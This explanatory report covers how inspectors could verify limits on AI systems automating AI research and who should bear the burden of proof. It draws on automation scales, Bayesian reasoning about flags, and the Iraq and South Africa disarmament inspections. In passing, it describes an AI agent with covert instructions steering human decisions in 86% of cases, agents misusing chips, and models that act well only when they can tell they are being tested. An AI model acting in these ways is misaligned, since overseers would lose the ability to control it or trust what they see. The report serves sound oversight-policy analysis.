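# How inspectors could check whether a company is automating AI development, and who bears the burden of proof

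## AI systems that develop AI, and the limits proposed on them

AI development automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better ones, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. In 1964, long before this was possible, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human work.

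The frontier companies, meaning those that build the most capable models, have not closed that loop, but they use their own models heavily in their research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported from a closed workshop of company researchers, officials and academics that staff often use new models before their public release, and that each generation takes over tasks people used to do. During 2026, company employees, heads of state and campaigners began asking for ways to slow or cap the automation of AI research. Whether anyone could enforce a cap depends on what it limits, and "automating AI research" covers several different things.

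### The steps of the work

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts on thousands of specialised chips until the model performs well. Much of the research at a frontier company is a search for changes that would make training produce a better model. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model will reason better if it is given more worked mathematics early in training. She first has to get her question prioritised over others that need the same chips. She then designs a test that compares a small model trained with the extra mathematics to an otherwise identical one trained without it, and chooses how to measure the difference. She writes the code and prepares the data. The runs can take days, and somebody has to monitor them and restart them when they crash. Afterwards she works out whether the gain is real or noise and writes up the result for colleagues. Somebody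 senior then decides whether to include the change in the next large training run, which is too expensive to repeat casually.

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, sorted more than sixty AI R&D tasks into six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. It modelled the list on O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Toner and colleagues use two broader categories: scientist's work (forming hypotheses, setting priorities, interpreting odd results) and engineer's work (coding, debugging, working on datasets). They also count designing better AI chips as part of AI development.

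AI entered AI development through engineering work. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, the problem with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude isolated the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take a person two or three days.

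AI systems have also begun to design experiments. Anthropic gave a group of agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% of the gap between the task's floor and ceiling, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Decision-making has shifted to AI the least. People still set the larger research directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research.

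Epoch AI rates each task on a six-point scale of automation, which Anthropic has since used in its own reporting. The middle column below summarizes each level, and the right-hand column applies it to one task, monitoring a training run.

| Level | What AI contributes | Example: watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | An engineer reads the charts unaided |
| AL1, marginal | An occasional convenience, such as a lookup | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
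| AL2, assists | Real speed-ups on parts of the task; the human mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the run's progress; the engineer checks and uses it |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks under close direction; the human makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI traces a crash and suggests fixes; the engineer picks one and restarts the run |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request; the human supervises, corrects and approves | Told to keep the run healthy, AI diagnoses and repairs faults; the engineer approves |
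| AL5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | AI keeps the run going for weeks and nobody looks in |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. For example, the boundary between AL3 and AL4 depends on whether a person "directs" the AI or "supervises" it, and two honest raters could watch the same work and disagree. The list also describes how people do AI research today. Future systems might skip some of its tasks, such as writing memos to each other, or improve in ways the list leaves out.

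### Four separate questions

People debating automation tend to conflate four questions: how autonomously AI performs a given task, what share of all the work it does, how much faster progress becomes, and who decides. A company can score high on one and low on the rest.

Anthropic puts more than 90% of its AI development work at AL3 or above, but says that Claude leads only 26% of it. Either figure could be called the share AI does, depending on how much autonomy AI must have for the work to count. A company-wide percentage can also hide what a regulator would most want to find, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. Two companies, each with ten equal lines of research, could both report that AI leads 10% of their work. At one, AI might lead a tenth of the tasks in every line, so people have a hand in all ten. At the other, it might lead every task in a single line and nothing elsewhere,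 and that line may already be running as a closed loop.

Speed is different again. The acceleration factor is how many times faster AI capabilities improve now than in a stated earlier period, and it does not rise in step with the share of work that AI does. The reason is Amdahl's law, a result from computing about processes in which only some steps get faster. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

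1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole goes about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the remaining 10% would limit the overall speedup to 10 times. This has happened in practice at Anthropic, where human review became the new bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. Progress can also speed up with no change in AI's role if the company buys more chips. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and that AI likely contributed.

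Pistillo and colleagues treat doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it as separate. Some decisions set direction, such as which questions to study and which experiments to run. Others authorise steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or the release of a model. AI could do every task in a project at AL4 while a person still had the power to stop it. People can also have formal authority over a decision but little control over it. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favour in 86% of cases.

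### The calls of 2026

In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) took up this idea and noted that nobody had settled what would count as meaningful approval.

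In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It acknowledged that this was far off. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many other uses, and a company that secretly continued while the others stopped could take the lead.

In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Clark reprinted the full text in *Import AI 467*. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and noted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed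 to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for development to be slowed now.

On 21 September a group of leaders issued a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 21 countries and the European Commission backed the appeal and wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. Two writers at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, thought this too slow. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the talk of pacing on the institute's behalf but asked for practical solutions. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) cited the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, and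 urged countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel also noted that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just proposed on-site inspectors.

### Five kinds of limit

Most of these statements don't specify what an inspector should look for at a company. The current proposals, and the measures that might support them, fall into five kinds, and an inspector would need to establish a different fact to check each kind.

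*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for a ban on classes of research, a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty is meant to stop progress towards AI far smarter than people until somebody knows how to build it safely, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The draft caps the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single arithmetic steps). Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a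 Chinese model from 2025.

A cap on computation would not be enough by itself, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Officials can monitor frontier training by tracking the thousands of costly, specialised chips it needs. Research depends on people, or now AI agents, with ideas, so Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers and similar sources to check it. An inspector would have to establish what a piece of research is about and where it leads, but not whether a person or an AI did it, which removes most of the measurement problems above. Judging where research leads would still be difficult, because a technique that makes training cheaper can serve an ordinary product as well as a superintelligence. Scher and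 colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

**A ceiling on the share of work that AI does** is the plainest reading of Brakel's demand, though he names no percentage. To measure that share, somebody must choose the unit (tasks, hours, lines of code, chip time) and the automation level at which work counts as AI's. The total amount of work also grows when AI does jobs that people wouldn't have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of error at Anthropic. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years, and nobody would have spent that long on it. Such work raises AI's share without displacing any human decisions, and a crude ceiling would forbid it.

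Clymer and colleagues define automation by its effect on productivity instead of by a count. On their definition, AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering" once a company would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. This is closer to what people mean by dependence on AI, but it compares two hypothetical events, so inspectors could not find the answer in a company's logs.

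**A ceiling on the acceleration factor.** In its August 2026 report on the employees' letter, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, mentions AI development above a certain speed as one thing that "pacing" might cover. To calculate the acceleration factor, an inspector would divide the current rate of progress by the rate in a base period, using an agreed measure. Anthropic wrote in June that the length of task AI models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before, which gives a factor of 7/4, or 1.75. The result depends on the measure. IFP reported in August that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up. If the rule covered only acceleration caused by AI, the inspector would also have to subtract the acceleration caused by extra chips and staff.

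**One proposed limit is to require a human decision at named steps.** The scientists' red line of 2024 is a limit of this kind. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a list of reserved decisions might include approving a costly training run, scaling up an experiment, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. They ask companies to disclose such lists, which is weaker than a legal duty to follow them. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", without saying which. This looks like the easiest limit to check, because each approval records who gave it and when. But the inspector has to establish that the person actually made the decision, and the 86% result shows that a signature may be weak evidence of that. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing this by adding deliberately flawed proposals to the queue and counting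 how many the humans overrule.

**A ceiling on the capability of models in internal use** would restrict the tool and leave the company free to organise its work. IFP wants the US government's AI standards centre to draft thresholds for unacceptable risk from AI systems that do AI development, with a response ready if a model crosses one. Such thresholds could use the measure in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, which defines a "3x AI" as a system that speeds up the labour of AI research threefold. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill of June 2026, would require developers to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, the ability to materially accelerate or automate AI development. An inspector must first establish whether the company has disclosed every model it has, which may be the harder task, and then what the most capable one can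 do.

Clymer and colleagues, whose paper came out of a two-day workshop of twenty experts from several countries, propose conditions for developers to meet rather than ceilings on AI development. By the time agents do most internal research, they argue, a developer should still thoroughly understand how its systems are trained and tested, and should be able to detect agents that grossly misuse its chips. The second threshold comes when agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly (for example, within a year), with little human help and less than 100 times the computation of a frontier training run. Before then, the developer should promptly tell its home government about new catastrophic risks and have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing its critical software. Inspectors would then audit safeguards, which is more familiar work than checking a ceiling,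 but the conditions would not slow a company that meets them.

### Doubts about limits

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines are wise, which the study defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reporting on how far automation has gone.

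The participants' objections to red lines bear directly on inspection. One observed that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it stands for. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but may have little to do with a runaway loop of self-improvement. Another thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". It was unclear where self-improvement begins, since software has long helped to write better software. A red line could also be set too early, blocking useful work, or too late to help.

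The interview findings call for some caution. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited partly through personal networks, and one researcher alone developed the coding scheme. The interviews also predate the events of 2026. But the objections are arguments, so their merit doesn't depend on how many people hold them.

IFP makes the fullest case against imposing limits quickly. It argues that slowing frontier AI would hold back growth, technology and medicine, while the harm this would avert is still uncertain. Companies may well automate their research fully and see progress only continue on its existing trend, because data runs short or because skill at checkable problems doesn't carry over to messy ones. A limit that bound only American firms could give Chinese firms an advantage, and a new regulator could end up serving a few incumbents. Toner and colleagues add that new data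 may not settle the matter soon, because experts start from such different assumptions about how AI research works.

IFP nevertheless proposes that governments set thresholds now, based on careful analysis. If serious harm occurs and nobody has prepared, it expects panic measures, citing the proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. If a company crossed a threshold, governments would use incentives to move its chips and researchers from the riskiest automation into safety work and wider use of existing models. Progress under this system might still be much faster than today.

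This position is reasonable, and it depends on measurement as much as a ban would, because a threshold has no effect until somebody can tell that a company has crossed it. IFP would have Congress require companies to disclose information about risk management, incidents and the written rules for how models should behave. The gap in the plan is that companies could still choose whether to publish how much of their research AI does, how often people step in, and how they divide their chips between uses.

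## Who has to prove what

Whatever limit a government chooses, inspectors will sometimes find unclear evidence. Suppose an inspector asks for the logs of the AI agents that worked on a training run, and a third of the logs are missing. The company blames a storage failure, and it may be telling the truth. The burden of proof determines which side must prove its case, and therefore which side loses if the truth is never established.

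The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden of proof. American courts use three main standards. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than false. Some civil claims need "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Only the first standard has an obvious probability attached, just over 50%.

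Lawyers also separate the duty to produce evidence from the risk of losing when the evidence is inconclusive, and the two can fall on different sides. A company might have to hand over every agent log it has, while the inspector still has to show that the logs reveal a breach. The distinction is useful for AI rules because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

### Proving that something is not happening

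If the rule is that a person must approve every large training run, one log of an agent starting a run without approval is enough to prove a violation. The company can't prove with any one document that this has never happened anywhere, because even a thousand properly signed approvals don't rule out another run that nobody approved.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) discusses this asymmetry in agreements between states. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a large amount of varied evidence to show that it lacks one. It can give a convincing account of what a known team of researchers does, but it can hardly show that no other team exists. It can point to its laws and to prosecutions under them, but it can't easily show that there are no secret orders to ignore those laws.

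Harack and colleagues describe three methods inspectors can use. Inspectors build the process around declarations, which are lists of sites, projects, people or equipment. Each entry is a concrete claim that somebody can test. They also look for omissions and inconsistencies in the declarations, to catch and discourage cheating. Finally, they keep accounts of any essential input whose total quantity is known, such as computing power.

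Suppose a company owns 100,000 AI chips and inspectors can account for the work of 97,000 of them. The company might still have an undeclared project, but that project could use at most 3,000 of the known chips. Harack and colleagues add that secretly made chips would make such accounts misleading, though a country that spends heavily on known production has less left for secret production. If the rule concerns automation, inspectors also need to know whether a person or an AI system was directing the work on the declared chips, which chip accounts don't show.

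How a government words a limit therefore affects whether a company could ever meet the burden of proof. A company could reasonably bear the burden of proving that a named person approved each training run above a certain size, because that claim covers a finite list of runs, if the chip accounts are good enough to show that the list is complete. A ban on classes of research, or a ceiling on the share of work AI does, would require the company to prove something closer to "No AI system directs research here", which is a negative claim about the whole company.

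### What a flag is worth

Checks are sometimes wrong, so the choice of who bears the burden of proof also determines who is harmed by the errors. If 100 of 1,000 firms break the limit, a check that flags 80% of violators and 20% of compliant firms will flag 80 violators and 180 compliant firms.

The check flags 80 of the 100 violators and 180 of the 900 compliant firms, so only 80 of the 260 flagged firms, or about 31%, are violators. The other 740 firms pass, including 20 violators, so about 3% of cleared firms are violators. Most flagged firms are innocent even though the check is right about 80% of the time, because compliant firms outnumber violators nine to one.

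When the flag is the only evidence, the burden of proof decides the outcome for all 260 flagged firms. If each firm must prove its compliance and cannot, all 260 lose, and the regulator stops 80 violators but also punishes 180 firms that did nothing wrong. If the inspector must prove a violation on the ordinary civil standard, all 260 win, because only 31% of flagged firms are violators and the standard requires a probability above 50%.

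Neither result is obviously right. It depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a firm is a violator, *W* the cost of penalising a compliant firm and *M* the cost of letting a violator carry on. Penalising has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and holding back has an expected cost of *pM*. Penalising is the better choice when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If missing a violator and imposing a wrongful penalty are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 20% if missing a violator is four times as bad as a wrongful penalty, so a flag that indicates a 31% chance of a violation is enough. It rises to 80% if the wrongful penalty is four times as bad. The size of the penalty changes *W*, so the same flag might justify a further week of inspection but not a shutdown.

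The inspector can also gather more evidence. Before the check, the probability that a firm is a violator is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A violator is four times as likely to be flagged as a compliant firm, so a flag multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9. A second flag, from an equally accurate and independent check, raises them to 16 to 9, or 64%, which would satisfy the civil standard. Three such flags raise the probability to 88%, and four raise it to 97%. A flag followed by a clean result returns it to 10%.

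However, independence is hard to achieve. Two checks that use the same company logs will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second flag adds little evidence. An interview with an engineer or a power meter reading might add more than a better analysis of the same logs.

The chance that a flagged company is guilty also depends heavily on the assumed rate of violation. If half of all firms broke the limit, one flag would mean an 80% chance of guilt. If one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 4%. There are only a handful of companies at the frontier, so nobody can estimate this rate from experience. Inspectors would have to guess it, and the companies would dispute the guess.

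### Rules in between

A regulator doesn't have to choose between making every suspect prove its innocence and making the inspector prove everything.

**A presumption triggered by missing records** would let the inspector assume that missing logs contained evidence of a breach until the company shows otherwise. This removes the advantage of destroying them. The presumption is harsh on a company whose storage really failed, so in American federal courts a judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that a party meant to deprive the other side of them. Because intent is hard to prove, a regulator might instead ask whether a competent company would have kept the records.

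**A burden that shifts after a first finding** spares most firms from having to prove anything. The inspector must first make a finding, such as a flag, and the firm must then answer it. In the example, suppose that 90% of compliant firms have records good enough to answer a flag, and that 10% of violators can fake them. Then 18 of the 180 wrongly flagged firms and 72 of the 80 flagged violators fail to answer, so a firm that fails has an 80% probability of being a violator.

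This works only because compliant firms can usually answer. If only half of them could, 90 would fail along with the same 72 violators, and the probability that a firm that fails is a violator would drop to 44%. The table compares the rules. The figures for how many firms can answer are invented, like those for the check.

| Rule | Violators penalised (of 100) | Compliant firms penalised (of 900) | Chance that a penalised firm is a violator |
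|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged firms must prove compliance, and none can | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Burden shifts after a flag; half of compliant firms can answer | 72 | 90 | 44% |
| Two independent checks must both flag the firm | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Burden shifts after a flag; 90% of compliant firms can answer | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Inspector must prove a violation and has only one flag | 0 | 0 | – |

**A duty only to keep and produce evidence** is the mildest of these. The law lists the records, sets how long the company must keep them, and punishes a failure to hand them over. The company does not have to prove that it is keeping to the limit. This duty is easy to check, because an inspector can simply see whether the approval records for March, for example, exist. But the inspector still has to find any violation in the records, and a company could comply by delivering more logs than any inspector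 could read.

These options work well together. A company that knows in advance which records to keep can use them to answer an inspector's finding later, and it has little excuse for gaps. The duty to keep records has to come before any demand for proof, and in the best-known attempt to make a suspect prove a negative, that duty came too late.

### Iraq after 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq declared its chemical weapons and missiles but denied having biological or nuclear programmes. That summer, by its own account, it destroyed weapons and materials with no inspectors present.

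UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document by the UN inspectors, describes how this hampered every later check. Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the documents, so inspectors could not establish how much it had got rid of or when. In July 1995 Iraq admitted it had produced biological agents on a large scale. The general who had run its weapons industry defected the next month, and Iraq then handed over boxes of records from his chicken farm. UN inspectors left in 1998 and returned only in November 2002.

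Under *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002), false statements or omissions in Iraq's weapons declaration, together with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a further "material breach" of its obligations. In *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, Hans Blix (2003), who led the inspectors, said Iraq had to present forbidden weapons for destruction or provide evidence that none remained. Iraqi officials thought they should have the benefit of the doubt. Blix told the Council that "presumptions do not solve the problem" and refused to presume either that the weapons existed or that they didn't.

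In practice, the refusal to presume anything left the burden of proof on Iraq. According to an air force document, Iraq dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but Iraq had declared that it used 19,500. Blix treated the other 6,500, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, as unaccounted for. Such a gap could mean hidden bombs or poor bookkeeping during a long war. Iraq also said it had destroyed about 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991, but Blix found no convincing evidence that it had.

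Some of the gaps looked deliberate. Iraq resubmitted an old document with its table of imported material for growing bacteria removed and the pages renumbered. It named about 400 people from its weapons programmes, although earlier inspectors had known of more than 3,500. Inspectors asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad, and none would speak without an Iraqi official present or outside the government's monitoring office.

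Further searches left most of the open questions unresolved, because the inspectors lacked documents, testimony or physical evidence. By mid-February they had made over 400 visits to more than 300 sites and found only a few empty chemical munitions, according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* (2003). A later United Nations report (2003) counted more than 550 inspections.

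UNMOVIC tried to set a burden of proof that Iraq could meet. It sorted about 100 unresolved issues into 29 groups and suggested what Iraq could do about each, partly so that the demands would not grow whenever Iraq satisfied one. UNMOVIC found it fairly easy to describe what was unresolved, but often hard to list every way of resolving it. Iraq had declared that it did nothing forbidden in the years without inspections, so inspectors had no known stocks or factories to start from. Blix told European diplomats in February that Iraq could not prove this negative but could make it plausible, for example by producing documents and opening underground facilities. A British summary of the conversation appears in *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*, part of the UK's Iraq Inquiry.

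After an American-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003, its investigators, the Iraq Survey Group, could question imprisoned officials and read captured files. The group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the chapters that follow it judge that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and they report no credible sign that it made more. The group thought Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons too but could not document that it had destroyed all of them. Fragments of up to 25 bombs might still have been undiscovered.

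So even investigators with free access to the country could not fully establish what the UN had asked Iraq to prove. Iraq had largely disarmed, but in a way that left too little evidence. The inspectors also had good reason to doubt Iraq's word. The Survey Group found that it kept giving the UN information it knew was false until the invasion, and that its intelligence service ran undeclared laboratories.

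A company that deletes its agent logs this year to save money could not recreate them if a government later made it account for this year's work. If AI rules required companies to prove what they did before they had to keep records, the rules would punish this company as well as a guilty one.

### South Africa's records

South Africa also dismantled its nuclear weapons before any inspector saw them, and it also destroyed documents. Inspectors nevertheless ended up broadly satisfied.

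The government had built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh when it decided in 1989 to stop. By September 1991 it had melted down the highly enriched uranium from all of them. That month it signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The president told the public about the weapons only in March 1993, one day after officials finished destroying most of the programme's classified papers. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how the agency then investigated.

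South Africa had kept the most important records, those of the plant that enriched its uranium. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a part richer in the isotope uranium-235 and a part poorer in it. It creates no uranium-235, so the amount that goes in must match the amount that comes out, apart from losses. The inspectors' first calculation didn't balance. A shortfall could have been a measurement error or uranium-235 in a hidden bomb.

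The team went back four times to question officials and examine many thousands of operating records, including those for periods when the plant was shut, and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its design. The discrepancy shrank until it was within the normal uncertainty of such data. The inspectors also estimated how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have made, and their estimate was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. They audited the transfers of that uranium between the agency that produced it and the arms company that built the bombs, and concluded that all of it had come back.

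South Africa's records still had gaps. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, because the staff had regarded it as ordinary metal, and nobody had kept a record of dismantling the first device. The IAEA's inspectors reported these gaps without treating them as signs of concealment. The explanation was plausible, and the missing metal could not have served as the core of a bomb. South Africa had also let the inspectors into every site they asked to see, including ones it had not listed.

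The IAEA still worded its conclusions carefully. It found it "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent, and it "found no indication" that usable weapon parts remained. Neither phrase means it had proved that no bomb was hidden. The agency took far longer to reach the wider conclusion that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use. Abdul Samad Minty, the country's representative on the IAEA's board, said this took nearly 18 years and came in the agency's report for 2010.

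An AI regulator could use the same method but would have to work faster, because a verdict that took even two years would concern models that nobody still used. The method also fits AI less well. Inspectors can add up hours of chip time, a scarce input roughly equivalent to uranium, but they can't account for decisions in the same way. If the records omit an experiment that an AI system chose, the totals will still add up as long as the chip time is recorded under some other heading.

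South Africa was also unusually willing to be inspected. Blix said in 2003 that South Africa had chosen to give up its weapons and welcomed inspection as a way to be believed, while Iraq appeared never to have genuinely accepted the disarmament demanded of it. Comparing the two countries therefore can't separate the effect of good records from that of goodwill. An AI company might behave like South Africa if it had asked for the limit it faced, but might not if it had lobbied against it.

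### Should developers have to show that they are safe?

Some people want AI law to put the burden of proof on developers from the start. Under "affirmative safety", a developer must make a positive case that its system keeps risks below an acceptable level. If the law also requires approval before use, the developer may not deploy the system until a regulator accepts that case. Drug makers face a similar requirement, since they must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they may sell it.

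The most practical argument for putting the burden of proof on the company is that it has better access to the evidence. A developer knows how it trained its model and can run any test it likes, while an outsider has to ask. If the regulator must prove danger, a company benefits from measuring little, because that leaves less evidence against it. Requiring the company to make the case gives it a reason to measure. Supporters also argue that the company takes most of the profit while the public shares the risk, and that some of the possible harms would be irreversible. In the terms of the flagged-firm example, *M* is very large.

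Critics reply that nobody knows how to prove an advanced AI system safe, so a rule that demands such proof is a ban, and its supporters should say so. If officials are unwilling to enforce it as a ban, the result may be worse than one. Developers might submit thousands of pages that only a large company could afford to write, or prove some narrow fact that has little to do with catastrophe, such as that a model never uses a certain word. Delay also harms people. American drug regulators, for example, have often drawn criticism for keeping useful medicines from patients. And if the rule binds only the more careful developers or countries, the less careful ones may build advanced systems first.

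Supporters have several answers. One is to lower the standard of proof but keep the burden on the developer. Regulators approve a medicine on good evidence, even though drug trials do not prove it harmless. An AI developer could similarly present its risk assessments, its safeguards and the results of serious attempts to make the model misbehave. This makes the rule workable but provides weaker assurance. "We looked hard and found nothing", like the IAEA's "no indication", is only as reliable as the search. A model might also behave well because it can tell it is being tested.

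Another option is for the regulator to accept evidence about how the company trained the model as well as how the model behaves. To test a finished model for deception, an examiner may have to outwit a capable system that is trying to hide it. It might be easier to show that the training gave the system no reason to become deceptive. It is doubtful that anyone can yet make that argument convincingly, but companies would have little reason to try if the regulator accepted only behavioural tests.

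Some supporters accept the charge. They think nobody should build a system unless someone can make a reasonable case that it is safe. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, takes this position for the largest systems and a milder one for the rest. His draft treaty bans AI systems that took more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to develop. An international agency could lift the ban only on "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI safely. Developers of systems that took between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations must show that they are following the rules, such as those on information security, risk assessment and outside audits.

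That split seems right about where the objection applies. A company can show that it followed a list of procedures, so requiring it to prove that isn't a disguised ban. Demanding proof of safety at the top level is a ban in practice, and Miotti calls it a moratorium. A limit on automating AI development could be either kind, depending on what companies have to prove. They can show that a person approved each large run. But if they had to show that no AI system anywhere in the building was leading a line of research, the critics' objection would fully apply.

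### What the law requires now

No law in force in the United States requires a developer to prove that its research is safe or stays below some level of automation. The state laws mostly require companies to produce documents and send some of them to officials.

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must also cover risk from internal use, meaning a company's use of its own models for its own work. The companies must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of that risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that these summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

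These duties cover automated AI development only indirectly. A California Assembly analysis of a draft of the bill defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as a model contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A company could automate most of its research, conclude that this creates no such risk, and never tell the state how much it had automated. The summary also contains the company's interpretation of the evidence, whereas the inspector in the earlier examples would want the evidence itself.

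Under SB 53, the state has to prove a breach, because the attorney general must bring a civil action and the side making a claim ordinarily has to prove it. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation. It is easy to prove that a company failed to publish a framework or send a summary. It would be harder to prove that a company departed from its own framework, because the company holds the evidence. The law contains one small duty to preserve evidence. Companies may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive material from what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years.

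New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The law now closely resembles California's. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it requires the same summaries of risk from internal use, every three months unless the company and the regulator agree on another reasonable schedule. If the regulator must agree, a New York company has less freedom than a Californian one to choose a slower schedule.

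In New York, a report of a critical safety incident must also state whether internal use was involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system and can write further rules. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the office and the attorney general share enforcement. Here too, the state has to make the case against the company. The office's rule-making power may matter more than the law's text if the office uses it to specify what a summary must contain.

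Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The audits give the state some evidence not written by the company, but they don't shift the burden of proof. The value of that evidence depends on the auditor's access and independence.

European law comes closer to putting a burden on developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce its risks. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to substantiate the argument.

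The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how to meet those duties. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that the stricter duties cover. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider when looking for serious risks. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign has more to explain, because it must demonstrate some other adequate way of complying.

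To fine a company, however, the European Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding requested documents or supplying misleading ones, which is easier to prove. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. It is much less clear how far it applies to a model that a company uses only internally, for research.

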